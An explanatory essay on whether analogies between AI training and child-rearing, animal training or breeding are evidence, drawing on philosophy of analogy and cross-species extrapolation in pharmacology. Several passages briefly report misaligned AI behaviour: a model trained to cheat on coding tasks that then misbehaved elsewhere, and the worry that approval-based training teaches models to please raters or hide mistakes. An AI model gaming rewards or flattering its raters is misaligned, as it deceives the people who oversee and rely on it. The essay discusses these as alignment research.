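# When comparisons with child-rearing, animal training and domestication are evidence about AI training

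## Comparing AI training with upbringing and breeding

Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They pass large amounts of data through an artificial neural network, and a program adjusts the network after each error. The resulting system is hard to predict, and people who try often reason from processes they know better, such as bringing up a child, rearing an animal or domesticating a species. An inference of this kind is a *developmental comparison*. Its *source* is the better-known case (the child, the animal or the bred population), and its *target* is the case it draws a conclusion about, the training of an AI model.

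In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose basing AI training on child-rearing. They argue that today's models learn skills first and values second, so the values are easily removed. They would have developers rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I", which reads *Moby Dick*, learns forestry from a kind grandfather, and meets simple definitions of honesty before hard ethical dilemmas. They ran no experiment, but they predict that knowledge, skills and values would then be much harder to separate, and that undesirable traits would probably take root less easily later, just as a child needs a stable environment to mature.

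In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems' aims fit people's), replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimistic conclusions from natural selection. Yudkowsky had argued from the fact that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but humans invented contraception. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. If people were breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible (ready to accept correction), he expected the offspring to stay that way across the range of behaviour humans now show. With careful breeders in charge throughout, he thought the process might plausibly fail only at abilities very far beyond those of present humans. Nobody has bred humans this way, however, and Christiano made the point in a list he described as "mostly stated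 without argument".

In a 2025 television interview, which Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create the main techniques of neural networks, likened humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who should worry unless very sure that the grown animal will not want to kill. The warning is conditional, and no forecast follows from it. Hinton did give a forecast in the same interview, a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, and called it a "wild guess".

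### The stages of model training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called *weights*. A large language model has billions of them. Training normally changes the weights but not the network's layout. The stages of training differ in what the network works on and what counts as an error.

*Pretraining* is the first stage and uses by far the most text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error, or loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves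 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens, and the resulting network can continue almost any kind of document, including a conversation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* points out that such a network can already serve as a rudimentary assistant by completing the assistant's lines in a dialogue with a user.

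*Fine-tuning* uses a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. The weights start at their pretrained values, and the arithmetic can be the same as in pretraining. The network becomes more likely to give answers like those in the examples.

Training on reward, or *reinforcement learning*, supplies no answer to copy. The model writes several answers of its own, and something scores them: human raters, a second network that has learned to predict the raters, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program passes its tests. In the simplest version the weights move in proportion to

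$$(R-b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer}),$$

where $R$ is the score, $b$ is the average score, and the last term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. Answers that beat the average become more likely and the others less so. The reward is a number in the rule that changes the weights; the model gets nothing that corresponds to a piece of food.

Fine-tuning and reward training make up *post-training*, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. How deeply this changes the model is unsettled. Anthropic thinks post-training mostly refines a human-like character that the model learned to simulate from text, but is less sure whether it also gives the model its own goals, and notes that its scale grew substantially during 2025. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends. The model can still learn a task from the text it is given,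 which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the weights.

### Rearing, training and breeding

Learning within one lifetime changes one nervous system. Rearing is what caregivers contribute to that learning over years, through protection, example, company and instruction. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik describes caregivers as both passing on the goals and values of earlier generations and giving children a safe place to try new ones, which may include rejecting the old. Parents have limited control over what a child finds rewarding, because much of it is innate.

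Animal training is narrower than child-rearing. A trainer picks a behaviour and arranges consequences so that the animal performs it more or less often. The learning still takes place in one animal's brain and draws on appetites and fears that the trainer did not put there.

Breeding changes a population without changing any individual animal. The breeder chooses which animals reproduce, and over generations the inherited variants behind the preferred traits become more common. Selection can act only on variation that happens to arise, and animals do not pass on what they have learned through their genes.

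Everyday comparisons often don't distinguish between breeding, upbringing and training. A guide dog is bred from selected stock, raised in a household and then trained, so a prediction that AI systems will turn out "like dogs" could rest on any of the three. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub depends on the distinction. It is alarming mostly because an owner can rear the cub by hand and train it, but its ancestors were not bred for tameness.

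### Which stage matches which process

There is no agreed way of lining these processes up with the stages of model training. Pretraining has the most candidates.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and an early member of OpenAI, compares pretraining with evolution. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with enough built in for later learning to work. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge but hardly any knowledge itself, since the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy granted much of this. He answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds general circuits for picking up patterns, and that only the circuits resemble what evolution provides. His example of a zebra that runs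 within minutes of its birth suggests that some species inherit more knowledge than Patel allowed. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) gives a little support to the idea of an inherited head start. It used a simulation to examine how selection could give neural networks a structure that helps them learn, though the journal's assessment called the evidence incomplete.

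Aydin and colleagues instead compare pretraining to childhood, because most of a model's patterns of reasoning form during pretraining. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes an opposing view. A pretrained network learns from records of what people wrote, and in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton denied that animals learn from anything similar. He said that they learn by predicting what will happen, trying things and seeing the consequences, and that nobody shows an infant the correct way to move its eyes. Patel replied that seal hunting in the Arctic has too many steps for anyone to reason out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. That left them disagreeing about how much of human learning is imitation. If it is only a small part, pretraining resembles only a small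 part of childhood.

Lifetime learning could also be compared to what a model learns within a single conversation. Patel compared evolution, which shapes a brain that then learns by other means, to gradient descent, which shapes a network that then learns from its context. He calculated that training one version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, leaves about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token read, while each token in the context adds some 320 kilobytes of working state, roughly 35 million times as much. Storage is a crude measure of learning, but the gap fits Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection and the context as working memory. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to evolution, not childhood, and the model's "lifetime" ends when the conversation does.

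Animal trainers and AI developers both strengthen behaviour by its consequences, but their learners bring different things to the training. A trainer who withholds food relies on a hunger the animal already has. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that natural selection left animals with drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction, in a world where failure can mean death. A language model starts as an imitator of human text, and developers then shape it by rewards for completed tasks and by the approval of users. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for problem-solving, as opposed to motor skills like throwing a ball through a hoop. If he is right, the stage of AI training that looks most like animal training now teaches models things that animals and people mostly learn some other way.

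Christiano compared breeding with AI training as a whole, rather than with any single stage, because breeders and developers both choose what to favour, a power that parents mostly lack. The mechanics are less alike. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of one network directly, whereas a breeder has to wait for suitable offspring. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used this difference to challenge arguments from natural selection. Pope estimated that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. The animal then dies and its learning is lost, while the genome has changed by only one small step. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. AI developers run no such two-level process, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Dog breeding does have the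 same two levels, since every puppy starts learning afresh, and to that extent the objection also applies to Christiano's comparison. It does not affect his point about control, and Pope's conclusion in this argument is about how fast abilities grow, not whether a system stays friendly.

### Three uses of an analogy

Some comparisons help explain a claim but aren't evidence for it. Anthropic found that training a model to cheat on coding tasks also made it behave badly elsewhere, and that this wider effect went away when the training instructions explicitly asked for the cheating. The company likened this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. The comparison helps readers understand a result that the experiment had already produced. Hinton likewise offered his tiger cub comparison as the best way to understand the danger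 "emotionally".

An analogy can also suggest what to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls this the heuristic role and gives a case from 1934. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made mice bend their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The analogy led him to conjecture that meperidine might also relieve pain, but it took tests on animals and then on people to settle the question. Analogies can also suggest research that leads nowhere. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched for years for harmonic patterns in the light they give off, until quantum mechanics explained the spectra differently. Gopnik's column uses its analogy as a suggestion, since she writes that thinking about caregivers "might" help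 with alignment and names no outcome. So does much of the proposal by Aydin and colleagues, who say they are offering food for thought.

The remaining use is to support a prediction, which the encyclopedia calls justificatory, and only here is an analogy evidence. Evidence for an outcome, in the sense used from here on, is something that should change one's probability for it. The point of comparison is the *base rate*, how probable the outcome would be without the analogy. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

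$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

Let $H$ be the claim that values present from the first token are harder to remove from a model, and let $E$ be the finding, if true, that early stability makes children steadier. Suppose we give $H$ a 30% probability before considering $E$. If $E$ is twice as likely when $H$ is true as when it is false, the probability of $H$ rises to about 46%. If $E is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 30%, however apt the comparison feels. Facts about children do not depend on facts about language models, so $E$ can be evidence about $H$ only if something affects both, such as a general tendency of learning systems to keep what they learn first.

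By this definition, even weak support counts. Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeds made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify checking it against other facts. John Stuart Mill, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability. Pope argues that once we understand why something happened in evolution and know that the cause is missing from AI development, we should leave evolution out of the forecast altogether, even as an illustration. For predictions, this follows from the rule above, because the ratio is then one. But banning illustrations goes too far, since they can make an idea clear without making it more likely. Pope does have reason to worry that readers will mistake them for evidence.

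Removing a comparison often shows how an argument uses it. Aydin and colleagues still have an argument without the comparison to a child: if all the training text passes through one "I", skills and values become tied together and are harder to separate. Experiments on neural networks could test that claim. Christiano's forecast about friendliness, however, loses most of its stated support without the comparison to breeding, so that comparison has to serve as evidence.

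Aydin and colleagues justify the comparison with children by arguing that, for aligning an organism with general intelligence, "there is only one class of examples we have", namely people, though they grant that one should not rely too much on human-like intuitions. Easwaran, reviewing Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, similarly observes that analogies are weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything stronger. This explains why these comparisons are common in discussions of AI, but it does not change the ratio in Bayes' rule, which depends on what the source and the target have in common, not on whether other examples exist.

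## When an argument from analogy supports its conclusion

In an argument from analogy, the premises are that the source resembles the target in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has this feature too, or something like it. One such argument is that training a model resembles bringing up a child in several ways, and children with warm parents tend to become kind adults, so a model that gets warm training will tend to be kind. The premises could be true and the conclusion false. Good and bad arguments share this form, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling them apart. Philosophers have proposed tests that fall short of a rule, several of which build on a table that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966.

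*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest example, which someone might draw up when wondering whether there are people on the moon.

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

Hesse called the comparisons across a row *horizontal relations*. *Vertical relations* run down a column and connect the features of one case, usually as cause and effect. On Earth, for instance, people need the atmosphere to breathe. The known similarities make up the *positive analogy* (both bodies are spheres) and the known differences make up the *negative analogy* (only Earth has air). The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The prediction is always about one of these features, because an analogy is needed only when the answer isn't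 already known.

The table lists one similarity between the moon and Earth, their round shape, and one difference, the moon's lack of air. The difference nearly settles the question, while the similarity barely matters, and only the vertical relations explain why.

### Counting similarities

John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9, provided we know both of them well. In 1785 Thomas Reid had argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they circle the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Mill rejected this argument because too much about the planets was unknown.

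The strength of an analogy can't be measured by counting similarities and differences, because properties don't come in countable units. A child and a language model both use English, which could be one similarity or, word by word, thousands. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, asks how one could possibly weigh a shared colour against a difference in size. Any list of similarities and differences is also a biased sample, because people who favour the conclusion look for similarities and their critics look for differences. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, which, like a child, learns from experience and has a keeper who may treat it kindly. A model has roughly as much in common with the cub as with the child, but the two comparisons support very different predictions about how the model will turn out.

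The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which similarities give the conclusion no support. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" between swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, the first matches the third. The same is true of line segments and length. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so by analogy congruent line segments should too, which is absurd. Mill could reply that he counted only resemblances not known to be irrelevant. That answers this example, but somebody then has to judge relevance before counting the resemblances, and the argument's strength depends mostly on that judgement.

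### Matching structure

Dedre Gentner's theory is the best-known alternative in psychology to counting similarities. A battery resembles a reservoir because both store and release energy, whether or not both are cylindrical. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which belong to one object, from relations, which hold between objects. When people compare an atom with the solar system, they discard the sun's yellow colour and keep the fact that planets revolve around it. They also keep "more massive than" but drop "hotter than", because mass, distance, attraction and orbit all constrain one another, while heat has no part in that system. Gentner's *systematicity principle* is that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to such a connected system. The rules depend only on the form of the relations, not their content.

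The systematicity principle fails as a test of whether a conclusion is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example from C. P. McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and probably more favourable to life than it is now, but present-day Mars is more like Antarctica because it shares the cold and everything connected with it. By the systematicity principle, the analogy should therefore give more support to life on Mars today than to life there 3.5 billion years ago. It actually gives less, because cold works against life. The same could happen in a comparison between child development and AI training. If children who crave approval learn to hide their mistakes, then training a model on approval makes it more like a child but also gives us a reason to expect less honesty from it.

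Gentner set out to explain how people interpret analogies, so treating this as a refutation would be unfair. Her approach has a separate step for evaluating inferences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in that step an inference should fit the structure, contradict nothing already known about the target and, where there is a goal, be relevant to it. Pietsch thinks structure-matching suits analogies that help build concepts, such as Maxwell's use of the mathematics of heat to describe electricity, but not those used to make predictions.

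Psychological research gives a reason to distrust the analogies that come to mind most easily. In an experiment described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people had to make a persuasive case about a situation that had the same underlying structure as a film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. Similarly, a chatbot may remind people of a child because it talks like a person.

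### Hesse's conditions

Hesse thought an argument from analogy should rest on the vertical relations. Her *causal condition* requires that the shared features be causally connected to the predicted one in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target. Under her *no-essential-difference condition*, the argument fails if someone has shown that the target lacks a property or causal relation essential to the source. The causal condition rules out the argument about swans, and the no-essential-difference condition rules out the one about people on the moon. Hesse also required some observable similarity, which critics consider too strict because it devalues analogies that rest on shared equations, such as the one between gravity and electrical attraction.

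The causal condition excludes some good arguments, such as mathematical analogies, which involve no causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew that the twelve properties went together with the thirteenth, but he knew of no causal link between them. Pietsch sensibly amends the condition to let a correlation support a prediction if it results from some causal connection, such as a common cause, but not if it is accidental. Franklin's argument meets the amended condition because all thirteen properties result from electricity, though he could not have been sure of that in advance.

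Bad arguments can also meet the condition. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, and in both cases the medium plays a causal part. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must also have a medium, the ether, but the idea lost support after relativity theory. The philosopher John Norton uses this example in *The Material Theory of Induction* to argue that a causal link in the source is not enough to support the conclusion. The analogy looked strong before the relevant discoveries, so a general warning against weak analogies would not have helped.

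The word "essential" makes the other condition difficult to apply. Physicists had built a theory of heat conduction on an analogy with fluid flow. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat isn't conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. But a difference can matter for one conclusion and not for another. A language model has no body, which rules out predictions about how it will walk but perhaps not about how it will argue. Pietsch ties the condition to the prediction, which carries over if the source and target differ only in ways that are causally irrelevant to it. For example, we can expect a drug that cures mice to cure people, even though people have no tails, if tails have nothing to do with how the drug works. He admits that irrelevance depends on context. The stars at someone's birth normally have no influence on that person's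 life, but they may if the person believes in astrology.

### Bartha's two requirements

Paul Bartha keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but doesn't require them to be causal. His first requirement is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. This connection may be a cause, an explanation, a proof or a statistical link. His second requirement is *potential for generalization*, which means that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A *critical difference*, one that breaks the connection, would be such a reason.

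Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, so Hesse's condition might seem to forbid the inference. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, looks at the proof instead. If the perimeter is fixed, the two sides add up to a constant, $x+y=c$, and the area is

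$$A = x(c-x).$$

The derivative of the area, $c-2x$, is zero when $x=c/2$, which makes $y=c/2$ as well, so the rectangle is a square. The critical factors in the proof are the formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter stays fixed, and a calculus test for finding a maximum. Boxes have similar formulas, we can hold the corresponding quantity fixed, and calculus has a similar test for functions of two variables. The extra dimension doesn't invalidate anything the proof depends on, so the conjecture about cubes is reasonable.

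Under Bartha's approach, the person making the argument generally lists the critical factors in the source and looks for their counterparts in the target. At least one counterpart must be known to exist, and none can be known to be missing. Factors that nobody has checked don't count against the argument, so the test is easy to pass when people know little about the target, as is often the case with AI. Bartha concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy that his approach may be too permissive.

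### Norton's common fact

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton gives up the search for general tests of analogies. He argues that every good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy", and that we should assess the analogy by investigating that fact.

His main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with it. Sunrise on Earth likewise reaches the peaks before the plains. The common fact is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Once we accept it, the rest is geometry. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the lit region and just touches a peak at distance $d$ beyond it forms a right triangle with the moon's radius $r$, so the peak's height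 $h$ satisfies

$$(r+h)^2=r^2+d^2.$$

Galileo estimated that the moon's highest mountains were about four miles high. His reasoning depends little on Earth. As Norton points out, he could equally have described a head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. The uncertain step is accepting that the common fact holds for the moon. Galileo suspected that a dense substance covered the moon and affected light, so he had to assume that this substance wasn't producing the bright points as a kind of mirage.

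Engineers treat some analogies in this way. A hot gas flowing through a cooler pipe loses momentum through friction and also loses heat, and the Reynolds analogy equates the two processes as $f/8=\mathrm{St}$, where $f$ measures friction and $\mathrm{St}$, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer isn't, the equation is useful where it holds. Measurements, rather than a weighing of similarities, showed that it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and is a fairly poor approximation for turbulent gases. No developmental comparison has an equation like this or a comparable record of where it fails.

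Bartha replies that people often reason by analogy because they don't yet know the common fact. The theorem covering rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions comes after the conjecture about cubes, so it can't be a premise for it. Archaeologists interpret ancient European cave art by comparing it with similar images that the San people of southern Africa use to represent religious ideas and hallucinations. A fact broad enough to cover both, such as that humans use certain images for such experiences, is too vague to support the inference. Telling archaeologists to find the common fact gives them little guidance when that fact is itself in doubt.

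Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts much of this as an account of how scientists search, but says his subject is what justifies an inference. He holds that an inference from analogy is sound if a true common fact exists, even when the scientist cannot state it, and is otherwise a fallacy, however reasonable it looked. On this view, the physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no justification. The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions, but the difference matters to forecasters, who have to decide before learning whether the common fact is true. Norton offers them no way to find out except by investigating the target. Daniel Steel has examined this difficulty for inferences between species.

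### Warm parents and warm training

The argument about kindness looks like this in Hesse's table, with a column added for the type of analogy.

| Child (source) | Language model (target) | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| hears people talk | trains on what people wrote | positive |
| parents praise and correct it | developers reward and correct it | positive |
| parents are warm | training conversations are warm | positive, if this counts as warmth |
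| depends on parents for food and safety | has no such dependence | negative |
| becomes a kind adult | ? | the prediction |

The model's entry in the last row is empty. Someone who counts similarities would fill it because there are three matches and only one difference. Someone who matches structure would reason that parent is to child as developer is to model, so if warmth leads to kindness in the child, it should also do so in the model. Neither method requires anyone to check that warmth does lead to kindness in children.

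Hesse's causal condition requires that parents' warmth help make their children kind. A correlation between the two is not enough, because kind children could have warm parents even if warmth had no effect. For example, both could have inherited the same temperament. Until someone rules this out, the comparison with child-rearing has not been shown to meet the condition.

To meet Bartha's requirements, the argument must also explain how warmth leads to kindness, because that determines which factors are critical. If children copy the way people around them treat others, a model trained to continue human text has a counterpart to copying, and its lack of dependence on parents may be harmless. If children instead become kind because they need their parents, grow attached to them and so come to care what others feel, that lack of dependence, the fourth row, is a critical difference and the argument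 fails. The original argument names neither route, so its empty cell is on the child's side, which was supposed to be the familiar one.

For Norton, the missing entry would apply to both columns. It might be the claim that any learner which has copied considerate behaviour in enough situations will also show it in new ones. Experiments on models could support or undermine this claim. If it were true of models, the argument could do without the comparison with children, much as Galileo's could do without the comparison with Earth.

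### Worth testing and probable

"Plausible" can mean that an idea deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends distinguishing these meanings. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. The analogy made this law worth taking seriously, out of the many that fitted what people then knew, but it didn't show how likely the law was. Passing Bartha's test likewise shows only that an idea is "worthy of investigation".

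An idea with only a one-in-twenty chance of being right can also be worth testing if the test takes few resources and the answer is important. Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his list of similarities between lightning and the electrical fluid.

Bayes' rule changes a probability in response to new evidence, but analogies often use facts that everyone already knows. Someone who has already considered the effects of upbringing when judging how AI will turn out learns nothing when a writer repeats them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that analogies instead help set the starting probability, by showing that a hypothesis is serious enough for later evidence to matter. A new discovery about the source of an analogy can still change the probability. For example, a new drug trial in animals can change the probability that the drug works in people, provided we know enough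 about what that species shares with humans.

If warmth leads to kindness through copying, the argument about warm training is worth testing. Developers could fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks, using warm conversations for one and curt conversations for the other, and then compare how the models treat people in situations that neither set covered. The analogy is much less useful for estimating how likely warm training is to work. It doesn't show how often warm examples affect behaviour in new situations, or how kind the model would have been after ordinary training, and a developer who meant to rely on warm training would need to know both.

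## How biologists carry findings from one species to another

Toxicologists feed suspect chemicals to rats because they cannot ethically feed them to people. Any biological difference between rats and people might change the outcome. Biologists therefore have long practice in deciding when to trust an inference from one species to another, and they have often found out later whether they were right.

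### The extrapolator's circle

A toxicologist who uses rats to learn how a chemical affects people has to know that rats resemble people in the relevant causes. But seemingly she could know this only if she already knew how the chemical affects people, and then she wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

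The simplest approach is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the two species. Another approach is to treat the finding as a hypothesis and test it in the target species, but researchers usually study another species because they can't run that test. According to *Models and mechanisms*, an adequate solution has to work with limited information about the target and tolerate some causally relevant differences between the species.

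For AI, the circle arises for a slightly different reason. Developers can experiment on their current models far more freely than doctors can on patients, and when a direct test is easy, a comparison with children adds little. But developers cannot test models that nobody has built yet, or stage every situation that is rare or dangerous, and forecasts about AI are often about these cases.

### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

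Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps from cause to outcome in the source, then compare source and target at the steps where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. Suppose a chemical $X$ causes a disease $Y$ through a chain of steps:

$$X \to A \to B \to C \to D \to Y.$$

When $X$ affects $Y$ through steps $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, in that order, researchers can compare the two species at $D$ and skip the earlier steps if every important difference at those steps would also produce a difference at $D$. They still have to check what happens between $D$ and $Y$, and the shortcut fails if $X$ can also affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $D$.

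Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but something else could explain the correlation. Researchers therefore had to work out whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and people, though somewhat faster in mice, so a researcher who studied only this phase would have thought mice were a reasonable model for people. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and people do not.

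In the livers of living rats, a product of aflatoxin then attaches to the DNA base guanine, forming an adduct. The affected cells have unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaces a guanine-cytosine pair. Researchers saw the same kind of mutation in several types of cell in the laboratory, including human cells. They also found it in activated oncogenes, which are genes that can drive cancer, in rats given aflatoxin but not in untreated rats.

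Rats were therefore the better model, and researchers could establish this without following the whole process in a living person. Human cells had even more adducts than rat cells, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as large as in rats. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, so the difference in quantity might not be due to species.

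Comparative process tracing reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it. Steel writes that its reliability depends on "correctly identifying the points at which significant differences" are likely to arise. Toxicologists knew to look at metabolism because it often determines whether a substance causes cancer. People who compare children with neural networks have much less experience of where the two differ.

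They can still make an informed guess. One example is the argument that warm training will make a model kind. If children become kind by copying, they encounter considerate behaviour, pick up a general pattern from it and apply that pattern to new people. Models also encounter considerate behaviour, but they are most likely to differ from children in which pattern they pick up. A child may learn that other people have feelings, while a model may learn only that gentle wording belongs in a certain kind of conversation. The most informative comparison would use situations where a response can be gently worded without being considerate, such as when a user needs to hear bad news.

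### Four strategies, and which of them work for AI

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists process tracing as one of four strategies for extrapolating from animals to people. The simplest is enumerative induction, which relies on counting species. If a drug works in mice, dogs and monkeys, it will probably work in people too. This strategy requires no knowledge of how the drug works, but it is risky because people may be the exception.

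Phylogenetic reasoning uses common descent. If many related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, so its other descendants probably have it too. The inference works because evolution can change an inherited trait only in small steps, each of which must produce a viable animal. It can still fail between close relatives. Chimpanzees and humans share about 99% of their protein-coding sequences, but AIDS researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that chimpanzees with HIV did not develop the symptoms seen in people (Green, *Animal Models of Human Disease*).

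In robustness analysis, biologists look for the same result in species that are unlike one another. Every species differs from humans in some way that could make its results misleading, but different species are unlikely to give the same misleading result for unrelated reasons. In 1913, an experimenter showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries. Researchers then found the same effect in other species, though not in rats or dogs. They didn't yet understand the mechanism, but the agreement between such different animals made it reasonable to expect something similar in people. Explaining the exceptions can also reveal what the effect depends on.

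A child and a neural network have no common ancestor, so we can't use phylogenetic reasoning to compare them. A language model does learn from what people wrote, which is a different kind of causal link, but training need not build the model by making small modifications to whatever produces the same behaviour in a child. Counting species is possible but provides weak evidence, so the comparison has to rely mostly on process tracing and robustness analysis.

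Robustness analysis is harder to use for AI than for medicine. Rats, dogs and children all inherited their brains from a common ancestor. If all three react to some treatment in the same way, the cause might be a feature that brains share and artificial networks lack. Adding a fourth animal would not rule this out, so a useful comparison would have to include learners without brains, such as artificial networks of different designs.

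### Compactin and TGN1412

In 1972, Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated compactin, the first of the statins, which doctors now prescribe widely to lower cholesterol. Compactin strongly blocked an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol, but it hardly changed blood cholesterol in rats, and Sankyo nearly dropped the drug.

Endo continued to study compactin and found out why it hadn't lowered cholesterol in rats. Their livers responded by producing more of the enzyme that the drug blocks, which cancelled its effect. This suggested that compactin would work in species that don't compensate this way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. The rat result was misleading because nobody had checked whether rats regulate the enzyme as people do, and the result alone gave no sign of the difference.

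Animal tests of the antibody TGN1412 were misleadingly reassuring. The antibody activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor on them called CD28. Its developers hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. They tested it on two species of macaque and saw no serious harm. These monkeys seemed an excellent choice because the outer part of the receptor, where the antibody binds, is the same in them as in people. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed the match in 25 monkeys.

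On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the drug at one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys. Within 90 minutes, their immune systems were releasing large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction known as a cytokine storm, and within 16 hours they were critically ill. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that all six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* mistakenly reports one death. *Living in LALA land?* mentions permanent injury to some of the volunteers.

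Effector memory T cells, which remain after earlier infections, caused the reaction. These cells carry CD28 in people, but *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that they don't in the monkeys, so the drug could not activate the monkeys' cells. This may not be the full explanation, because activation also depends on another part of the antibody, whose role researchers seem to have underestimated.

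*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls the general problem *masking*. A cause may influence an outcome through several mechanisms, which can cancel or amplify one another. In both cases, the test animals and people shared the mechanism that researchers were studying, but rats also had a mechanism that hid compactin's effect, and people had one that made TGN1412 dangerous. Similarly, showing that a model learns from examples much as a child does would not be enough to predict its character, because training on reward might also teach it to please its raters, which could undo what the examples had taught.

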